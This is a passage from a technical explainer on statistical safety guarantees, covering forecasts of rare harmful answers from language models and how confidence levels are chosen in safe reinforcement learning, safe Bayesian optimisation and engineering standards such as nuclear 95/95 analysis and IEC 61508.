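For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻³·⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 0.6, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

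| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 145 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 20 |

The last two rows are forecasts that are sensitive to the slope. The last figure would be 1 in 8 if the factor after 1,000 queries were 0.5, and 1 in 58 if it were 0.7. The line is straight if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the extremes of many distributions approach. Jones and colleagues justify assuming a Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how language models improve during training.

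They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Each figure below is the average error in powers of ten, converted to a factor:

| Forecast | Extrapolating the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 50 | 240 |
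| Share of queries above a high threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

The forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. Given an average error of a factor of 50, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, Jones and colleagues report that 86 percent were within a factor of ten.

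The method did better when harmful answers were less rare. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Predictions for the most dangerous query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest elicitation probability rose from below one half in the test to above one half in deployment, the method predicted the rise 75 percent of the time.

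### What an extrapolation can't guarantee

These accuracy figures are not confidence levels. A developer who used the forecasts for the most dangerous query as upper bounds would have set the bound too low 34 percent of the time. Multiplying each forecast by ten would still have left up to 28 percent of them too low. Jones and colleagues provide no uncertainty estimates, so a developer can't widen the margin to reach 95 or 99.9 percent confidence. They also assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries, and they checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test.

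Later work has the same difficulty. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but its deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as its test set. The 7,725 queries were also paraphrases of 309 questions, so the two sets may have shared many questions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) checks its extrapolations against direct counts, one of which found 8 failures in 100,000 answers. Its 95 percent bands around the extrapolations leave out the uncertainty from choosing which points to extrapolate from and the possibility that the true relationship is curved. Bands widened to 99.9 percent would still leave out both sources of error.

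Estimation methods are useful because counting failures directly becomes impractical when the limit is very low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers output probabilities as low as one in a billion. Showing that a model's failure rate is below that limit takes 3 billion answers without a failure at 95 percent confidence, and 6.9 billion at 99.9 percent. The paper finds that unusually large values inside a language model can make one estimation method overestimate the probability of rare events, which would lead a developer to reject safe models.

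An extrapolation can also miss a type of query that never appeared in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability of this for a type that makes up a share ε of all queries. With m test queries and N deployment queries, the chance that the type is absent from the test but occurs in deployment is about

e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε))

If ε is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries followed by a million in deployment gives a 99 percent chance that the new type of failure is absent from the test but appears in deployment. In that case, the ten highest test scores contain no information about the new type, however well the line fits them. To reduce the chance to 5 percent, the developer needs about 300,000 test queries, and to reduce it to 0.1 percent, about 690,000. The failure-free formula gives the same numbers for a limit of 1 in 100,000. Directed testing could reduce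 these numbers only if the developer already knew where to look.

A forecast is therefore more useful for holding a model back than for certifying it. If the forecast predicts a dangerous query within the first week of deployment, the developer can investigate before anyone sends one. But a developer who needs 99.9 percent confidence still has to run the 690,000 queries, even when the forecast predicts no danger.

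## How the confidence level is chosen

In published experiments, researchers usually require 90, 95 or 99 percent confidence and often don't explain why. An operator could instead derive the level from the harm of a false certificate and the gain from a true one, although people will disagree about how large the harm and gain are.

### Levels in published work

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) tests new ways of ranking search results before showing them to users. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that tune a robot or a medical treatment by trying one setting after another, where a single unsafe trial can do damage.

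| Experiment | Confidence level | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (2015) | 95% | The new policy's average return is no lower than the old one's |
| Jagerman and colleagues | 95% for each of two bounds, 90% together | The new ranking policy earns at least as much as the current one |
| Thomas and colleagues, student grades (2017) | About 95% | Average prediction errors for men and women differ by at most 0.05 grade points |
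| RAND's mileage calculations | 95% | The cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers |
| GS and colleagues | 90%, shared over a group of settings | At most 5% of episodes fail |
| HC-RLHF | 90% | The average cost score is within its limit |
| *SMC-ES* | 99% | At most 1% of scenarios break a rule or fall short of the declared reward |
| Laroche and colleagues, two competing methods | 10% and 90% | The new policy is no worse than the old one |
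| Fiedler and colleagues | 99% | No unsafe setting is tried during a whole run |

Laroche and colleagues report choosing their two values by searching for the settings that performed best, which means they tuned for reward. GS, Jagerman and colleagues, and Fiedler and colleagues give no reasons for their levels, so convention is the most likely explanation. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose δ, and the 95 percent in their grades experiment is only an example.

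A shortage of data can also influence the choice, but less openly. Thomas and colleagues note that strict bounds such as Hoeffding's may need an impractical amount of data. They therefore keep δ but switch to an approximate bound, such as one based on the t-test. The stated level is still 95 percent, but the actual level may be somewhat lower.

They reject the idea that too little data justifies dropping the guarantee. As a possible compromise, they mention accepting a result if nobody else could use the same data to show with high confidence that it breaks the limit. This weaker standard reverses the burden of proof. If "high confidence" means 95 percent, a policy passes unless the data shows with 95 percent confidence that it is unsafe, which is equivalent to certifying its safety at a confidence level of 5 percent.

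Few of these experiments show how reward changes with the confidence level. Laroche and colleagues ran the competing algorithms at several values of δ, and the two banks' risk plots show the guaranteed return at each level from 50 to 90 percent. The Mountain Car, HC-RLHF, *SMC-ES* and CORE-RL experiments each used one level. GS and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to eight cost budgets and to four limits on the failure rate, from 1 to 10 percent, but kept the confidence level at 90 percent.

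### What the bounds cost a search engine

Jagerman and colleagues come close to measuring the loss, because they ran their method both with and without its confidence bounds. They study contextual bandits, a one-step form of reinforcement learning. The policy sees a situation, such as a search query, picks one action and observes the reward for that action only. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) works as follows:

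1. Run the existing production policy and record each action, its probability and its reward.
2. Train a new policy on these records, using importance sampling.
3. After every round, compute a lower bound on the new policy's average reward and an upper bound on that of the policy in use.
4. Switch to the new policy once its lower bound reaches the other policy's upper bound, and continue from step 1.

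The version without bounds switches as soon as the new policy's estimate is at least as high as the current one's, which amounts to a confidence level of roughly 50 percent. The researchers compared the two on a classification task, where the policy earns 1 for choosing the right label and 0 otherwise. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, SEA had earned 1,083 more than the production policy after 10,000 rounds, and the version without bounds had earned 1,936 more. The bounds had therefore cost 44 percent of the available improvement. The table gives the same percentage for all three data sets:

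| Data set | After 10,000 rounds | After 100,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (10 labels) | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| 20 Newsgroups (20 labels) | 44% | 13% | 4% |
| RCV1 (53 labels) | 39% | 15% | 13% |

Neither version performed worse than the production policy in any experiment, so the whole difference between them is reward lost to certification. This gap keeps growing, although it shrinks as a percentage because both versions keep improving. On 20 Newsgroups it rose from about 850 after 10,000 rounds to about 24,000 after 1 million, probably because SEA has to satisfy its bounds again each time it replaces one learned policy with a better one.

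The comparison favors doing without bounds because the production policy was easy to beat. The researchers deliberately trained it on only 1 percent of the training data. A company that has spent years improving its search engine would see more candidates that are worse than its current policy, so there would be more for the bounds to reject.

In the document-ranking experiments, when simulated users clicked almost at random, SEA never deployed a new policy on two of the three document collections, although a method that explored freely found improvements there. On the third collection, free exploration gave worse results than the production system, so not deploying was the right choice. The version without bounds did about as well as SEA under these noisy clicks, so lowering the confidence level would have recovered little. The obstacle was probably that the new policies learned too slowly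 from such noisy data.

The true confidence level may also be far from the nominal 90 percent. Jagerman and colleagues saw no bad deployment in any repetition and describe their guarantee as fairly loose. One reason is that SEA requires a separate margin for each policy's estimate. If each is a one-sided 95 percent margin from the normal distribution, and the two estimates have independent errors of the same size, the new policy has to lead by 3.29 standard errors of a single estimate. That equals 2.33 standard errors of the difference, which is the threshold for 99 percent confidence.

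Other features of the method weaken the guarantee. The 90 percent confidence level applies to each test individually, but SEA repeats the test after every round, up to a million times. It also trains the new policy on the same records it uses for the test, but the bound assumes a policy chosen independently of the test data. The absence of errors in the experiments is good evidence that SEA is cautious, but not that its error rate is below 10 percent in general.

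### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a way to find good settings for a machine in few trials. After each trial it updates a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that predicts the performance μ(x) of every setting x and the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction. SafeOpt, a widely used safe version, starts from some settings known to be safe and tries another only if its performance is above the safety limit even under a pessimistic estimate. That estimate starts from the lower bound

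μ(x) − β · σ(x)

The confidence factor β determines how cautious the method is. Fiedler and colleagues show that it can be computed as

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) )

B is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown performance curve, a measure of how complicated the curve is. R describes the size of the measurement noise, and λ is the noise variance assumed in the model. The determinant, det(I + K/λ), depends on the settings tried (through the matrix K) and grows with the number of trials.

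This guarantee covers every setting and every round at once, so the confidence level makes little difference to β. Suppose B is 10 and R/√λ is 1. Before the first trial, β is 12.4 at 95 percent confidence, 13.0 at 99 percent and 13.7 at 99.9 percent. Once the logarithm of the determinant reaches 20, raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent widens the bound by only 3 percent.

Factors this large can prevent the method from trying anything new. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they know of uses a rule of thumb instead, and they cite examples that fix β at 2, 3 or 4. In the example above, no confidence level leads to a factor of 2, since even δ = 1, which provides no guarantee, leaves β at 10 or more. A factor of 2 therefore does not mean 97.7 percent confidence there, although two standard deviations give that level for a single prediction under a bell curve.

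The researchers measured the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated performance curve whose true norm they knew:

| Confidence factor | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed with δ = 0.01 and the true norm | 0 |
| Computed with δ = 0.01 and a quarter of the true norm | 1,338 |

All these runs used the same curve, and other curves could give very different results. In a related test with 100 curves and β = 2, the true curve went outside the model's bounds at one or more points in an average of 27 percent of data sets. The standard deviation between curves was 39 percentage points, so the rule of thumb was much worse for some curves than for others.

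The last row of the table shows that when B is wrong, a stated confidence level of 99 percent can correspond to an actual level of 87 percent. Raising the stated level is a poor way to correct this. If B is set to 2.5 when the true norm is 10, β is too small by 7.5. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only 0.7 to β before the first trial, if R/√λ is again 1. Adding the full 7.5 would require a δ of about 10⁻²⁴.

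There is also no known way to derive a reliable value of B from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a value.

An operator who starts with a small factor and raises it until the unsafe trials stop has already caused the harm that the method is supposed to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues therefore rule out any tuning phase. They also don't compare the reward of a tuned factor with that of a computed one, because choosing a factor is easier when unsafe trials are allowed.

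*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) allows some violations and notes that a wider confidence margin reduces them but usually takes more trials. For safety-critical machines, the paper recommends adding physical interlocks and emergency shutdown conditions.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method, LoSBO, that has no δ in its safety rule. The operator supplies a limit L on how fast performance can change between settings and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring performance y at one setting, the method may try any setting at distance d for which

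y − E − L·d ≥ safety limit

If y is 5, E is 1, L is 2 and the safety limit is 0, every setting within a distance of 2 of the tested one is certain to be safe, provided the two assumptions hold. The operator can then adjust β freely, because it affects only which safe settings the method tries first. In the researchers' simulations, LoSBO also performed better than the computed-β version of SafeOpt on several kinds of curve.

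However, choosing E can still involve choosing a confidence level. Bell-curve noise has no maximum, so any finite E will sometimes be too small. If E is 3.09 standard deviations, a single measurement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too optimistic by more than E, but the chance that this happens at least once in 100 measurements is almost 10 percent.

### Two engineering conventions

Some industries set the confidence level by convention rather than letting the engineer choose it for each project. Nuclear safety analysis uses "95/95", which requires 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible outcomes stay within a limit. The first 95 is the confidence level, and the second sets how strict the claim is.

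An analyst can meet the rule by simulating an accident 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and checking that every result is within the limit. This is the failure-free test for a maximum failure probability of 5 percent. The test takes 90 runs at 99 percent confidence and 135 at 99.9 percent.

The extra 76 runs cost little compared with a reactor, but the worst of 135 results is usually worse than the worst of 59. Suppose, for example, that the simulated peak temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 degrees. The worst result is typically 113 degrees above the average with 59 runs, 121 degrees with 90 and 128 degrees with 135. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent therefore uses up another 15 degrees of the distance to the limit. The operator loses nothing if the design has 15 degrees to spare, but otherwise might have to run the reactor at lower power.

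IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lists how much failure-free operating history is needed to support a claim about software at 95 and 99 percent confidence. By the failure-free formula, the 99 percent figures should be about 1.5 times the 95 percent ones. The standard also defines four safety integrity levels. Each step up lowers the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten and so requires ten times as much history.

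When a failure would do more harm, an engineer following IEC 61508 mainly tightens the permitted failure rate and varies the confidence level only within a narrow range. This makes sense if the main worry is how often the finished system fails, but it does less to address the risk that the whole certificate is wrong, which δ controls.

### Deriving a level from costs

A simple model shows how an operator could choose δ from the consequences of the two possible errors. It is an illustration, and none of the studies in the table chose its level this way. The operator has one candidate policy, which is either exactly at the limit and counts as unsafe, or safely inside it. The model needs four numbers:

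- H is the harm done by certifying an unsafe policy.
- G is the gain from deploying a safe one, in the same units as H.
- q is the share of candidates that are unsafe before testing.
- μ is the safe policy's distance from the limit, measured in standard errors of the test.

The operator certifies the candidate if its estimate clears the limit by at least z standard errors. With Φ as the bell curve's cumulative probability, the expected loss is

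q · H · (1 − Φ(z)) + (1 − q) · G · Φ(z − μ)

The first term is the harm from unsafe policies that pass, and the second is the gain forgone when safe ones fail. A larger z reduces the harm and increases the forgone gain. The total is lowest where the two changes balance:

q · H · φ(z) = (1 − q) · G · φ(z − μ)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. The ratio φ(z − μ)/φ(z) equals exp(μz − μ²/2), and taking logarithms gives

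z = μ/2 + ln( qH / ((1 − q)G) ) / μ

The table applies this formula with μ = 3. The last three columns give the value of H/G at which each confidence level is the right choice.

| Confidence level | z | A safe policy passes | H/G if 10% of candidates are unsafe | If 50% are | If 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 91% | 14 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 75% | 110 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 46% | 1,100 | 120 | 13 |

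If half the candidates are unsafe, 95 percent confidence is right when the harm is about 1.5 times the gain, and 99.9 percent is right when the harm is about 120 times the gain. An operator who uses 95 percent for a system that could kill someone is therefore making an assumption about the share of unsafe candidates, the harm or the gain that may be hard to defend. In Jagerman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, almost every candidate was an improvement, so the share of unsafe candidates was close to zero. A very low confidence level earned the most reward, which matches the formula.

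The best level also depends on the amount of data. Four times as many episodes halve the standard error, which doubles μ. With q still at 50 percent:

| Test data | H = 1.5G: best level | Safe policy passes | H = 120G: best level | Safe policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much (μ = 1.5) | 85% | 68% | 99.996% | 1% |
| As before (μ = 3) | 95% | 91% | 99.9% | 46% |
| Four times as much (μ = 6) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.99% | 99% |

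When the harm is only 1.5 times the gain, quadrupling the data alone raises the best confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent. With that much data a safe policy passes easily, so requiring more confidence loses almost no reward. Using 95 percent whatever the sample size is therefore hard to justify by weighing harm against gain. When the harm is 120 times the gain and data is scarce, the formula gives a confidence level so high that almost no policy can pass the test, and the operator might as well keep the fallback policy and collect more data.

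The model assumes that unsafe candidates are only just unsafe. If they are typically three standard errors beyond the limit, even a lenient test rejects them, and with q at 50 percent the confidence level does not need to reach 95 percent until H is about 19,000 times G. Most of the robot policies that GS and colleagues rejected were far beyond the limit. But an operator who relies on this has to know something about the unsafe candidates in advance, whereas the ordinary guarantee holds however far beyond the limit they are.

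### Objections to weighing harm against reward

People will dispute H and q, because an operator can't calculate the harm of a kind of accident that has never happened, and nobody knows what share of next year's candidates will be unsafe. The formula uses only the logarithm of H, which slightly reduces the effect of errors in H. With μ = 3 and q = 0.5, someone who underestimates the harm by a factor of ten chooses a confidence level of 95 percent when the right level is 99.2 percent.

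Choosing too low a confidence level can also lose far more than choosing one that is too high. An operator who uses 95 percent when the harm is 120 times the gain has an expected loss of 3.0G instead of 0.33G, while one who uses 99.9 percent when the harm is only 1.5 times the gain loses 0.27G instead of 0.08G. Too much caution can never lose more than the available gain, but the loss from too little caution grows with the harm. An operator who is unsure about H therefore has a reason to choose the higher level, at least when a tolerable fallback policy exists. If the fallback itself does harm, as human drivers do, that harm belongs in G and increases the loss from delay.

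A second objection is that a developer who chooses the level usually receives most of the gain, while customers or bystanders suffer much of the harm. If the true harm is 120 times the gain but the developer would pay for only a tenth of it, a developer using the formula would choose 99 percent confidence instead of 99.9 percent. An unsafe policy at the limit would then pass ten times as often. Making the developer liable for the full harm would correct this in principle. If the developer couldn't pay for a serious accident, it seems better for a regulator or the customer to set the level.

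Some people will also object that certain harms should not be traded against reward at all, so that no amount of advertising revenue could justify a death. The Seldonian framework partly fits this view. The user sets the safety limit and δ first, and the algorithm then looks for reward only within them, however much more reward a looser limit would allow.

Someone who refuses to trade lives for money still has to choose δ, and so decide how small a risk is acceptable, because no test can offer certainty. They can base that decision on what the people exposed to the risk would accept, without putting a price on the harm.

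Fiedler and colleagues also base the choice on the consequences of failure, but they sort applications into classes instead of calculating a confidence level for each. If a robot's crash only wastes one experimental run, they consider a few crashes acceptable, since bolder trials can lead to a better policy. If a crash destroys the robot or hurts a patient, they recommend methods that avoid every violation with high probability.

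### Fixing the level before seeing the data

Whatever method the operator uses to choose δ, the choice must not depend on the data, as with the banks' risk plots. If an operator settles on 95 percent confidence only after learning that the SafetyCar policy passes at 95 percent but not at 99, the test no longer provides 95 percent confidence.

Writing down δ alone isn't enough. The operator can also influence the result by choosing among bounds, redefining a failure, adding episodes after a near miss or changing how many claims share the allowed error. A useful record made before the test therefore contains:

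- the safety limit and the exact definition of a failure;
- δ, and how many claims it covers;
- the bound, with any assumed range or noise level;
- the number of episodes, and when the operator may extend the test;
- the fallback policy that stays in use after a refusal.

The operator can plan in advance for a second test. For an overall confidence of 99 percent, the operator could allow an error of 0.8 percent in the first test and save 0.2 percent for a second one on fresh data. If the first test fails, the operator can improve the candidate and try again without weakening the guarantee. However, both tests are slightly stricter than a single test at 99 percent.

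Researchers can fix one confidence level for the deployment decision and still report rewards at others. For a finished policy with a fixed set of test episodes, this requires no new data. The failure counts that GS and colleagues published were enough to recalculate whether the SafetyCar policy would pass at five levels. The report should name the level used to decide deployment and present results at other levels for information only, so that readers don't mistake the most convenient result for the certificate.

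Comparing confidence levels takes more work for methods that learn while they run. The level determines when SEA switches to a new policy, and therefore which records it collects next. It also determines which settings SafeOpt tries. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the whole run at each level, preferably in a simulator, where an unsafe trial does no harm. The average reward should include runs that ended in refusal, using the fallback policy's reward. Otherwise, a level that rejects nearly every policy could look excellent because only the few that passed would be counted.
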